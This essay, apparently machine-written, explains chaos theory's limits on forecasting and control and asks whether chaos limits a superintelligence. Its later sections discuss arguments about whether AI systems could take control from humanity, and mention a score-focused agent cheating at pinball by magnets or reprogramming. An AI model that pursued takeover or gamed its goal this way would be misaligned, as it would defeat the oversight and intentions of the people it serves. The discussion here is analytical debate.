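Comparing two sets of conditions also takes a lot of computation. Lorenz observed that the difference between their average weather is much smaller than the variation in weather within each set. Suppose that winters in some region vary by about 2 °C from year to year, and that a warm patch of ocean raises their average by 0.2 °C. Measuring that shift to within 0.1 °C takes about 800 simulated winters with the warm patch and 800 without it. Measuring an effect half as large with the same relative accuracy would take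 four times as many. Every further set of conditions, such as another policy on emissions, needs its own ensemble.

None of these numbers depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. A forecast for next winter needs as many runs as one for next week, and each run takes longer. Forecasters therefore still need computing power after the system's exact path becomes unpredictable. In one respect it is more useful at that range, because a bigger computer can always add runs, whereas predicting the path further ahead would require unmeasured digits of the starting state, which no computer can supply.

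Researchers can now run far more simulations than they could in 1975. Lorenz wrote that year that large samples would probably take a prohibitive amount of computing, because the big models of the time ran at most about a hundred times faster than real time. Beucler and colleagues describe SamudrACE, a neural network that imitates a climate model of the atmosphere and ocean. On one graphics processor, it simulates about 1,500 years in a day, more than 500,000 times faster than real time. So far it imitates only a climate without rising carbon dioxide. If its developers can extend it to changing conditions, such networks could produce large ensembles with less than 1% of the computing that physics-based models need.

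### When the statistics depend on the start

Long-run statistics are a reliable guide to a system's future only if the system has a single set of them. Lorenz called such a system transitive. An intransitive system has two or more sets, and its starting state determines which one applies. For example, a marble in a gently shaken tray with two hollows stays in the hollow where it starts. If the tray is shaken a little harder, the marble stays in one hollow for a long time and then jumps to the other. Lorenz called such systems almost intransitive. He mentioned a conjecture that the Earth's climate is one of them, with ice ages and the warm periods between them as its two states.

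When a chaotic system jumps between states with different statistics, a forecaster who has watched only one state may have excellent statistics that fail completely after the next jump. Heninger and Johnson see this as a further limit on a superintelligence. They argue that predicting the statistics works for fairly simple chaos but fails if the statistics change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

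Better measurement may only slightly improve predictions of which state an intransitive system will end up in. If a forecaster knows the starting point to within a small error δ, the share of starting points whose final state remains in doubt typically shrinks in proportion to δ^α. Measuring ten times more precisely cuts that share tenfold if the exponent α is 1, but by only about a fifth if α is 0.1. *Rough basin boundaries in high dimension* (2020) reports a small α for the boundary between starting points that lead to different final states in a climate model with two such states. Fast chaotic weather can make a slow system's final state unpredictable, even if that state would be easy to predict without the weather.

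Statistics can also drift because outside conditions change. As the whole tropical ocean warms, past El Niños become a less reliable guide to the next one. In September 2026, the central Pacific was 2.84 °C above normal by the usual index, but 2.1 °C by the Climate Prediction Center's current measure, which is relative to the rest of the tropics.

### Precise but wrong probabilities

More runs bring the estimate closer to the model's probability, which may differ from the true one. Suppose the model's probability for an event is 30% and the true one is 35%. The forecast's typical error is 6.8 percentage points with 100 runs and 5.0 with 10,000. The extra 9,900 runs remove nearly all the sampling error but not the model's own 5-point error. A large ensemble may also mislead a user who takes its size as a sign of reliability.

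Stockdale writes that ensembles from a single model are typically overconfident. In April 2026, ECMWF's runs covered 1.7 to 3.3 °C for September, while a set of eight forecasting systems covered 0.2 to 3.3 °C. Pooling systems gives a wider and safer range, but in 2017 the outcome still fell outside the range of all three systems then available. To deal with overconfidence when estimating the chance of El Niño, IRI averages the forecasts of 27 models and sets the range of uncertainty from the size of past errors rather than the spread of the runs.

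Faulty small-scale physics is especially dangerous for ensembles, because their spread comes from the growth of small differences between runs. In a neural network without the real butterfly effect, the runs stay too close together, so the forecast looks nearly certain when it isn't. Developers therefore add uncertainty by other means. FuXi-S2S has learned from past weather how to make random changes to the network's internal state during each forecast, while Mahesh's team combined several separately trained networks.

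Predictions of the second kind have the same weakness, and it is harder to detect because there are no daily outcomes to check them against. Physics-based climate models disagree about how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide will cause, and much of the uncertainty comes from clouds and turbulence too small for their grids. Neural networks can fail more badly. Beucler and colleagues describe one trained on simulations of settled climates with different amounts of carbon dioxide. When researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the network's atmosphere warmed fully within about 90 days, much faster than the ocean could, which violated the conservation of energy. In its training data, warm seas and high carbon dioxide had always occurred together, so it could not separate their effects.

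The developers largely corrected this by training a new version on simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. Physics-based models had to produce those simulations, so the correction required a different kind of computing from running the network more often. The correction also brought the network closer to the model it imitates, which may itself be wrong about the Earth.

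## Measuring and steering chaotic systems

A forecaster who has reached the predictability horizon might buy better sensors instead of more computers. But the length of the forecast grows only logarithmically with sensor precision, as it does with any other gain in precision, so each tenfold improvement adds a fixed amount of time.

Each extra digit of precision is usually harder to get than the last. A common method is to average many independent readings, but the error of the average shrinks only with the square root of their number, so each extra binary digit takes four times as many readings. In the doubling map, each binary digit extends the forecast by one step. Forecasting ten steps further therefore takes about a million times as many readings, and twenty steps further takes about a trillion times as many.

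Sensors are much more useful to someone who keeps reading them. In the doubling map, a forecaster who reads ten binary digits of x once has lost track of it after ten steps, while one who reads only two digits at every step always knows which quarter of the range x is in. The second forecaster can never predict far ahead, but may not need to if they can also push the system.

### Correcting errors before they grow

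Feedback control means steering a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. A person balancing a broom upright on one hand does this by watching which way it leans and moving the hand under it. This keeps the broom up even though nobody could place it exactly enough to stand alone for a minute. The person only has to predict the broom's motion over the fraction of a second until the next correction.

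The arithmetic is simple. Let x be a system's distance from where the controller wants it, and let that distance double at every step unless the controller pushes:

x(next) = 2x + control

Unlike the doubling map, this system does not wrap round, so without control x moves ever further from the target. Suppose the sensor is wrong by up to 0.01. The controller pushes by minus twice the measured value, which cancels everything except the sensor's error, and that error doubles to at most 0.02. Each later correction does the same, so x stays within 0.02 of the target while the controller keeps working. Without further pushes, an error of 0.01 would grow past 1 in seven steps.

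### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

The mathematician John von Neumann, who ran an early project to forecast the weather by computer, hoped to control it in this way. The physicist Freeman Dyson summed up a talk he had heard von Neumann give at Princeton with the slogan "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the words to a book by Dyson, but writers often credit them to von Neumann. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000), for example, attributes them to him and dates them "circa 1950". When Dyson told the story again in 2009, he put a differently worded version in quotation marks.

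As Dyson remembered von Neumann's plan, computers would find the places where the air was unstable, and aircraft would then release smoke there to warm or cool the air by absorbing sunlight. A small change made early enough would stop a hurricane from forming. Von Neumann expected such control to be routine in the 1960s.

In von Neumann's own 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, control depends on prediction rather than replacing it. He suggested changing local climates by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over ice, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. He also suggested that people might correct or at least weaken hurricanes. He thought the main difficulty was predicting the effects of such interventions in detail, but that science was rapidly approaching the knowledge this required.

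Dyson thought chaos made the plan hopeless. In lectures in 1985, he argued that a small push to a chaotic system produces only another chaotic motion, never a stable and predictable one. Dubé and Després regard this as the usual view among physicists until 1990.

### Small pushes at the right moment

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that small pushes can turn chaotic motion into regular motion. Their method relies on the repeating cycles in a chaotic system, such as the one in the doubling map that goes from 1/3 to 2/3 and back. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many of these cycles. All of them are unstable, so the system passes close to one, follows it briefly and leaves. The controller picks a cycle and uses small pushes to keep the system near it.

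Dubé and Després work through an example with the logistic map, a rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). The controller can adjust r slightly. When r is 3.8 the rule is chaotic, and its simplest cycle is a single value, 0.73684, which the rule leaves unchanged.

The controller first needs two facts about the neighbourhood of that value. If x is too high by a small amount d, the next x will be too low by 1.8d. And if the controller raises r by a small amount e, the next x will be higher by 0.194e. The two effects cancel when

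e = (1.8/0.194) d ≈ 9.3d

The controller then waits until x comes within 0.0001 of the target. If x is 0.0001 too high, leaving r at 3.8 would put it 0.00018 too low at the next step. Raising r to 3.80093 puts it within a millionth of the target instead. After that, the controller needs to make only tiny corrections. Dubé and Després never changed r by more than 0.1 per cent, yet they held the system to cycles of one, two, four, five and seven steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each.

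In a system with two variables, the task resembles bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the centre from the front and back, and away from it at the sides. The controller cancels only the sideways motion. An experimenter can find the cycles and measure the two effects from recordings, without knowing the system's equations.

The main drawback is the wait for the system to enter the target window. In the logistic map, the window is 0.0002 wide and x varies over a range of about 0.77, so it would take about 4,000 steps to arrive if x visited all parts of that range equally. Sensitive dependence can shorten the wait, because a small push soon makes a large difference to where the system goes. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a simulated system that would typically take 10¹⁰ time units to come close to a chosen state on its own,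 but took about ten with well-chosen pushes. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reports the first laboratory experiment to steer a chaotic system quickly from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one.

Experimenters first held a real system to a cycle in 1990, the same year Ott and colleagues published their method. The system was a magnetoelastic ribbon, a metal strip whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) lists later successes with an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

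NASA had exploited the same kind of sensitivity earlier, by trial and error. Its spacecraft ISEE-3, launched in 1978, studied the solar wind from near a Lagrange point between the Earth and the Sun. A spacecraft there can keep pace with the Earth, but it soon drifts away if it is slightly out of position. In the 1980s NASA steered ISEE-3 past the Moon several times and on to a comet, and renamed it ICE. According to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info, a tiny nudge at a Lagrange point like this uses very little fuel but can greatly change a spacecraft's path. NASA later used the more refined mathematics of Ott and colleagues on Genesis, a mission that collected solar wind particles, according to the same source.

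A controller has to predict only the next step to hold a chaotic system to a cycle, but sending the system somewhere distant requires a longer forecast. To send a spacecraft to a comet with a nudge, engineers had to calculate where the nudge would lead. They could do so because errors near a Lagrange point take weeks to grow and ground stations could measure the spacecraft's position along the way.

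The method has worked mostly on systems that have a few variables and lose energy through friction or resistance. Systems that lose no energy have no attractor to draw them back, and Dubé and Després warn that the wait for the right moment may be far too long. *Data-Driven Stabilisation of Unstable Periodic Orbits of the Three-Body Problem* (2025) applies related ideas to three bodies under gravity, but calls controlling such systems a significant challenge.

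### How many bits control takes

Control theorists have worked out how little information a controller can manage with. In *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, Kawan and Delvenne (2014) state the result, which engineers call the data-rate theorem. For a linear system, the controller must receive at least

R = log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …

bits per step. Each λ is the factor by which errors grow in one unstable direction, and directions in which errors shrink add nothing.

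For x(next) = 2x + control, the minimum is log₂ 2, or one bit per step. Suppose the controller knows only that x is between −1 and 1. One bit is enough to specify whether x is positive or negative. If x is positive, it is between 0 and 1. Doubling stretches that range to between 0 and 2, and a push of −1 returns x to between −1 and 1, so the controller knows exactly as much as it did before. It can repeat this forever, but it can never bring x closer to zero, and the slightest disturbance can make the method fail. If x ever reaches 1.01, the next step can take it to 1.02 and the one after to 1.04.

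Reliable control therefore takes more than one bit per step. Two bits are more than enough, because they identify which quarter of the range x is in, and the range then halves at each step instead of staying the same. Even if a disturbance moves x by up to 0.01 at every step, two bits per step can hold x within 0.02 of the target permanently.

One bit per step is also the rate at which a forecaster loses information about the doubling map. The two rates are related. Yang and Liberzon (2025), in *Topological entropy of nonlinear time-varying systems*, note that for linear systems whose rules stay fixed, the minimum data rate for control equals the system's entropy without control.

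Forecasting and control need similar amounts of information, but at different times. Forecasting x a hundred steps ahead takes about a hundred bits at the start, which means one measurement accurate to about one part in 10³⁰. A controller that receives two bits per step collects 200 bits in total, but each reading only has to distinguish four positions. Over a thousand steps, the forecast would need an initial measurement accurate to one part in 10³⁰¹, while the controller could keep using the same two-bit sensor.

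The same comparison applies to Heninger's pinball, where errors grow at least fivefold per bounce. At fivefold growth, forecasting twelve bounces takes an initial measurement with about 28 bits of precision, while controlling the ball takes slightly more than 2.3 bits per bounce. A sensor that distinguished eight positions (3 bits) could therefore be enough. But the controller would also need some way to push the ball after every bounce, which Heninger's three discs do not provide.

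### Staying inside a region

Holding a chaotic system to one exact path requires cancelling all of its instability, but keeping it inside a permitted region can require cancelling less, because some of the instability only moves the system around within that region. Kawan (2020) proved in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* that, for a class of strongly chaotic systems, the data rate must be at least the total rate of error growth minus the part that does not lead out of the region.

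For example, suppose a system stretches small distances threefold at each step. Two thirds of the stretched region fold back inside the permitted limits, and one third lands outside. Holding the system to a single path takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per step. One of those bits specifies which of the two inner parts the system goes to, and a controller that only has to keep the system inside the limits can ignore it. By Kawan's formula, that controller needs at least 0.58 bits per step.

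The minimum falls to zero if an attractor already keeps the system in the region. The variables in Lorenz's three equations stay within their usual limits on their own, so keeping them there requires no measurement, even though errors in predicting them grow at 1.3 bits per time unit. Kawan proved that a controller can reach the minimum in two extreme cases, one where an attractor keeps the system in the region and one where all the instability pushes it out. Between these extremes, control may require more measurement than the formula suggests.

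A controller's goal therefore matters as much as how chaotic the system is. To avoid floods, a city needs only to keep rainfall below some level, not to choose each day's weather.

### Weakening a simulated cyclone

No attempt to weaken a real storm has been proven to work. In September 1961 an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Tropical Cyclone Esther, and another aircraft then measured less kinetic energy nearby. The United States continued such experiments until 1981 under the name Project Stormfury, but the experiments did not establish a reliable effect (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*).

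Later work has used simulations. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman returned to the idea that small, well-chosen changes could redirect the weather because the atmosphere is chaotic. Hoffman, John Henderson and others then looked for such changes using data assimilation, which forecasters use to adjust a model's starting state to fit observations. Sawada and colleagues count this work among the studies that intervened across the whole storm.

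They also object that most such studies tested an intervention by running one simulation with it and one without it, then treating the second as what would really have happened, even beyond the predictability horizon. In effect, this assumed that the controller could predict the future perfectly.

Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun devised a fairer test in 2022, the control simulation experiment. One simulation stands in for nature, and the controller receives only imperfect measurements of it. The controller uses these to estimate the present state, makes an ensemble forecast, and compares the runs with the best and worst outcomes. It uses the difference between their starting states to choose the direction of a small push, which it applies to the simulated nature. Miyoshi and Sun tried this on Lorenz's three equations, and others soon repeated it on similarly simple models.

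Sawada and colleagues applied the approach to a realistic cyclone simulated on a five-kilometre grid. The storm began with a central pressure of about 955 hectopascals, and the goal was to weaken it by raising that pressure to 960. Every hour, their controller took in new observations and ran 100 one-hour forecasts. It then treated the target pressure as if it were an observation from an hour ahead, and calculated which small change to the current state would best account for it. The controller could only remove water vapour, and only from the lowest layer of air.

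After 72 hourly interventions, the storm was weaker in five of the six versions of the experiment, and its strongest winds had dropped substantially. The versions differed in how many places the controller changed, and the one that changed the fewest failed to weaken the storm. Removing moisture was most effective about 250 kilometres from the centre. Drier air there weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, which release the heat that drives the storm.

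The area treated at once could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But the intervention was still large. It removed about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues equate this to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%, and suggest that a chemical film on the water might achieve it. Such films have cut evaporation by up to half under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on a stormy ocean.

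The controller also had advantages that no real controller would have. It used the same model that simulated the atmosphere, so it had no model error, and it received wind measurements accurate to 0.1 metres per second every ten kilometres. Sawada and colleagues did not measure how often the method succeeds and do not claim that real cyclones are controllable.

Other recent work is further from practice. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) reports that very little energy was enough to prevent extremes in a small set of equations, and proposes the same approach for real weather, calling it "Weather Jiu-Jitsu". In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), a program searched for ways to reduce rainfall in a weather simulator, but some of the larger interventions it tried were physically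 inconsistent and made the simulation fail. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) explores coupling one chaotic simulation to another so that the first follows the second.

Japan has a research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) searches for changes to the input of AI weather models that reduce the rain they forecast. It uses AI models because running many trials on physics-based models would take too much computing power. The risk is that AI models may be wrong about how the atmosphere would respond to a very small push, because many of them don't reproduce the real butterfly effect.

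### Whether speed can replace foresight

The essayist Gwern Branwen, replying to Heninger's essay on pinball, argued that faster control, better predictions and stronger interventions can substitute for one another. A very fast controller can manage with poor predictions and weak pushes, while a slower one needs better predictions or stronger pushes. Gwern's examples include the plasma in experimental fusion reactors, which would escape in milliseconds if fast control systems did not keep correcting it.

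In the simple doubling system, a controller that acts twice as often lets errors grow only 1.4-fold between corrections instead of twofold, so each reading can be cruder and each push weaker. But the controller still needs the same minimum amount of information per second, because it needs at least half a bit per reading instead of one but takes twice as many readings.

Claussen and Schuster (2004), in *Improved control of delayed measured systems*, tested what happens when the controller is slow. They count the time it takes to measure the system, to calculate a response and for the response to take effect. If these add up to a delay of τ steps, the plain method of Ott and colleagues fails once errors grow per step by a factor of

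1 + 1/τ

or more. A delay of one step is enough to defeat it in a system whose errors double, and with a delay of ten steps it fails if errors grow by 10% per step.

Prediction can remove this limit. The controller calculates where the system is now from its last measurement and a record of its own recent pushes. Close to the target, this works for any delay and any rate of error growth. But the system must start much closer to the target, by a factor that grows exponentially with the delay, so the controller has to wait correspondingly longer for the system to come close enough. If errors double at each step and the delay is ten steps, the wait is about 500 times as long as with no delay.

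Unforeseen disturbances set a firmer limit. Suppose random nudges move the doubling system by up to a thousandth at every step. A controller with perfect measurements and no delay can hold the system to within a thousandth of the target. With a delay of nine steps, the nudges it has not yet measured can grow into a combined error of about 1, a thousand times as much. Better calculation does not help, because information about those nudges does not exist when the measurement is made. A controller needs a predictability horizon longer than its delay, but not as long as its whole task. A faster computer helps if calculation causes much of that delay.

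Strength and foresight can also substitute for each other, up to a point. In the doubling system, a push ten steps early has about a thousand times the effect of the same push at the last moment. But the controller has to forecast all ten steps to choose the right push, and later disturbances must not drown out the push's effect. Someone who wanted to prevent a tornado with one flap of a butterfly's wings, as in Lorenz's example, would have to predict the flaps of every other butterfly.

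Gwern's claim is therefore right about trade-offs within these limits, but more speed cannot make up for too little information, and better prediction cannot make up for disturbances that nobody has yet observed. Gwern also suggests that a system which is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive elsewhere, so a controller can concentrate on avoiding the sensitive points. This helps with systems whose errors grow unevenly, such as Lorenz's three equations, but not with the doubling map, which doubles small errors everywhere.

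A strong enough intervention can sometimes work without any measurement. Another of Gwern's examples is Kapitza's pendulum, a rigid pendulum that stays upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. The motor needs no sensor, because the shaking makes the upright position stable. This resembles Kawan's case of zero information, except that an engineer has created the stability. Similarly, a sea wall protects a town from storms that nobody has forecast.

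### Weak pushes, many directions and opponents

A controller that can push only weakly has to correct errors while they are small. If its strongest push is 0.01, it can return the doubling system to its target from 0.009 away, but from 0.011 away the system moves to at least 0.012 away and keeps getting farther. Noise can cause the same failure by moving the system too far from the target for the controller to bring it back. Dubé and Després note that noise may interrupt control occasionally or prevent it entirely, and that a system's properties may drift until the controller's measurements of them are out of date.

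The controller also has to keep correcting the system, because the state it holds the system near remains unstable and errors start growing again once the corrections stop. If the error doubles at each step, a system held to within 0.02 of its target could be about 1 away six steps later.

Systems with many unstable directions are much harder to control, because the data rates needed for each direction add up and the controller must be able to push the system in every direction that matters. A cubic kilometre of turbulent air near the ground could hold about 8 × 10¹⁸ of the smallest eddies, which are half a millimetre across and turn over in a fiftieth of a second. If each eddy required one bit per turnover, complete control would take about 4 × 10²⁰ bits per second. No useful goal requires controlling every eddy, and Sawada's controller weakened a cyclone by changing only the moisture in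 one layer. But nobody yet knows how much information controlling a real storm would take.

Control also has unintended effects. Von Neumann expected that interventions in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate regions, and that interventions in one temperate region might affect another a quarter of the way round the globe. Past the predictability horizon, nobody could say what the weather would have been without the intervention, so if a storm struck another country three weeks later, neither the controller nor the victims could tell whether the intervention had caused it.

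Opponents are worse than random disturbances because they can always push in the most damaging direction. In the doubling system, the controller must be at least twice as strong as the opponent, even with perfect measurements and no delay. If the opponent can move x by 0.01 at each step, that displacement doubles to 0.02 before the controller's next push takes effect, and any push weaker than 0.02 leaves an error that keeps growing. Instability therefore favours whoever wants to disrupt the system. Von Neumann foresaw the same problem with the weather, warning that even the most constructive schemes for controlling the climate would rest on knowledge that also made climatic warfare possible.

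## Whether chaos limits what a superintelligence can achieve

A superintelligence would face the same limits on forecasting and control as any other agent. Some writers conclude that extra intelligence must at some point stop helping. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many of the systems that matter most, such as the weather, economies and human brains, are chaotic.
2. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict the particular future of a chaotic system beyond its horizon.
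3. Long-term success depends on predictions of that kind.
4. Beyond some point, therefore, greater intelligence gives little advantage.

Hardly anyone defends the argument in this bare form. Heninger and Johnson mainly defend the claims about chaos and prediction and draw a cautious conclusion from them. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the whole argument to long-term strategy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats chaos as one of several limits on how much AI can speed up progress.

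### Skills with a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson ask how much "headroom" there is above human ability. They define a superintelligence as a mind that obeys physical law but can have any amount of computing power, memory and bandwidth, so any limit they find also applies to weaker systems.

Headroom can be small because a task is very easy or because it is impossibly hard. Heninger gives examples from games in his work for AI Impacts. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a machine cannot do much better. A machine also cannot do much better than a person at predicting a pinball's path after many bounces. Chess leaves a lot of headroom because people fall well short of the best possible play. Computers have beaten the best human players since 1997.

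Heninger and Johnson think chaos theory can be used to prove that some skills have a low ceiling. They expect diminishing returns to intelligence wherever a system is chaotic, because an agent that cannot improve its predictions cannot use them to improve its plans. They accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

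One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that it merges two claims: that a superintelligence would not know everything, and that it would not be far ahead of humans. The reader imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. Such a system could not forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would still be vastly more capable than humanity.

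Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make human-level AI harder to build. A brain simulation would normally use a simplified model of each neuron. If real neurons magnify disturbances from their own proteins, the simplified model will not behave like the neuron, and the simulation may have to include proteins or even atoms. Another reader replied that brains reliably do very unlikely things, such as getting people to the Moon, so they must work on principles that a program could also use. A random number generator could supply anything useful that chaos adds.

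Chaos may prevent an exact copy of a particular brain without preventing a more capable mind of another kind, and events have supported this view. The economist Noah Smith, writing in Noahpinion in 2026, recounts how an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The model did this without simulating anyone's neurons.

### Human limits and natural ones

Nobody has measured how fast small differences grow in a society, so the claim that economies and politics are chaotic is a conjecture. Even where chaos is likely, it limits planning only if it acts quickly enough. Heninger notes that the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including that conditions inside a fault are difficult to measure.

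A short calculation establishes the limit on prediction for pinball, and several independent simulations support a limit for the weather. In most other fields, the only evidence of a limit is that people have failed, which could be due to human weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that skilled people are already near the limit in political forecasting and in persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) responds that human methods for predicting proteins' shapes had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

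The protein example is limited evidence about politics. A protein's sequence of building blocks largely determines its shape, so the shape could be predicted from the sequence, but the winner of an election ten years away may depend on events that nothing measurable today determines. Still, the example shows that a long period of failure is poor evidence of a natural limit.

Smith suggests there may be many regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, but stable enough for a machine to use. He calls them "cloud laws". Human language seems to follow such laws, since researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently. Smith wonders whether economics and turbulence are similar. A machine might learn to predict the average behaviour of turbulence much better than people can, but it could not recover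 unmeasured details of the starting state.

### Companies, queens and Swedish conscripts

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that long-term success depends on long-range prediction. Barak and Edelman defend this claim most fully in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), which is about whether AI systems could take control from humanity. They accept that AI will surpass present-day humans at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But people will have AI tools too, so Barak and Edelman compare AI systems that pursue goals over many years with people assisted by AI that does short-term jobs. They call a job short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software.

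Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, who might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive can understand this advice and check whether it works. The other company has an AI chief executive whose strategy makes sense only as a whole and pays off only if everyone follows it for years. The strategy resembles a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. Such trees are useful in chess because the rules never change and both players see the whole board. In business, Barak and Edelman expect unforeseen events to make such elaborate plans far less useful.

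They sketch how much skill it takes to forecast as well as possible at different lead times. The requirement rises at first, then falls, because beyond the horizon a simple rule of thumb does as well as anything else. Heninger disagrees that the requirement has to fall, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing how to use them also takes skill. He argues that the benefit of additional intelligence falls instead.

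The doubling map illustrates his point. Suppose one forecaster knows ten binary digits of the starting value and a rival knows twenty. Both forecast very well three steps ahead. Fifteen steps ahead, the rival still knows five digits and the first forecaster knows none. From the twentieth step on, neither can do better than long-run statistics. The rival's extra knowledge therefore helps most with forecasts of intermediate length.

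Barak and Edelman support their case with data on Swedish men, whom the army tested for cognitive ability before military service. The data come from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared the test scores and pay of men who later entered various occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
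| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

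The leaders generally earned more than the professionals but scored lower. Barak and Edelman infer that processing information quickly, which they expect to be AI's main advantage, matters less for long-term decisions. If this ability were the key to leadership, they write, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

Heninger, in his work for AI Impacts, offers another explanation: leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma, and people who excel at one may not excel at the rest. Suppose a company chooses the best of 1,000 candidates on four independent qualities that count equally. The winner will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average overall, but only about 1.6 on each quality. Leaders could therefore have moderate intelligence scores even if intelligence mattered as much as any other quality. An AI system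 might not face the same trade-off.

The data have other weaknesses. Swedish conscripts' scores run from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2, so even a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean. Medicine and law select people largely by exam results, which would raise doctors' and lawyers' scores whatever the time horizon of their work. Among chief executives, both scores and pay rise with company size, which suggests cognitive ability still helps at the top. Above all, the figures compare people with other people, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

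Barak and Edelman's second reason for doubting AI strategists concerns training. An AI system that learns by trial and error needs to succeed sometimes. If each step of a task has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps. A company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can. These problems would slow learning even without chaos, though good simulations or feedback along the way could reduce them.

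### Growth that has not settled down

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Forecasts of a chaotic system decay to fixed long-run statistics when the system stays within limits, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have limits too, but humanity is nowhere near them. Both have grown for long periods without settling into a stationary pattern, which leaves an AI system ample room to plan further ahead than people can.

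Barak answered that such a process combines a trend, which a simple baseline captures about as well as anything can, with a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. Complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, so over long periods the simple part accounts for most of a forecast's accuracy. Barak referred to mathematical results about functions of many yes-or-no inputs.

An election shows the kind of result he meant. Suppose 101 people each vote yes or no at random, and a clerk has a 1% chance of misrecording each vote. The clerk will name the wrong winner only about 6% of the time. But if the clerk has to say whether the number of yes votes is odd or even, the answer will be wrong about 43% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. A plan that depends on every detail is vulnerable to small errors in the same way.

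Kosoy did not think this settled the matter. Real-world processes run at many speeds, and the fast ones usually reach an equilibrium that influences the slower ones. A planner can therefore start from the slow processes and work backwards to the actions needed now.

Barak's reply is more convincing about forecasting growth than about producing it. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 7% a year and the other by 10%. After fifty years, the second is four times as large as the first. A simple baseline would have predicted this from their growth rates. But the faster company may have needed a lot of intelligence to find the extra three percentage points of growth each year. Finding each improvement could be a short-term job in Barak and Edelman's sense, and together the improvements would produce a large long-term advantage.

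### What pinball professionals do

In his essay on pinball, Heninger concluded that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. He also described how professionals avoid the parts of the table where the ball's path is chaotic. They catch the ball with the flippers, aim it carefully up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, and repeat this as often as they can.

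Gwern thought this refuted the essay's main claim. According to Gwern, professionals can keep a ball in play for days, limited mainly by fatigue, so the twelve-bounce limit on prediction barely affects their scores. Gwern asked whether a limit of 13 bounces, or 1,200, would have changed Heninger's conclusion.

The two were partly discussing different games. In Heninger's simplified version, the player launches the ball once and tries to keep it bouncing among three discs for as long as possible, so the limit on prediction also limits skill. A real pinball table has flippers and ramps, so a player can score without sending the ball into the unpredictable region. Heninger accepts in his later work that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table.

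An agent that cared only about the score would have still more options. Gwern listed nine ways to cheat, including steering the ball with magnets, reprogramming the machine and paying a professional to play. Similarly, a government that wants less hurricane damage could change its tax and insurance rules decades ahead so that fewer people build on exposed coasts, without forecasting any particular storm.

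Chaos restricts an agent most when its goal specifies a detail of a chaotic system that the agent cannot influence and no substitute will do. Nobody can know in March whether the afternoon of a June wedding will be dry, but a couple who only want to keep their guests dry can hire a tent.

### An argument that would also rule out people

Critics also object that the argument would apply equally to humans, who live in the same chaotic world and whose plans also depend on predictions. If chaos made long-term success impossible, people could not have built cities, eradicated smallpox or reached the Moon. They succeeded by finding the predictable parts of the world and relying on those.

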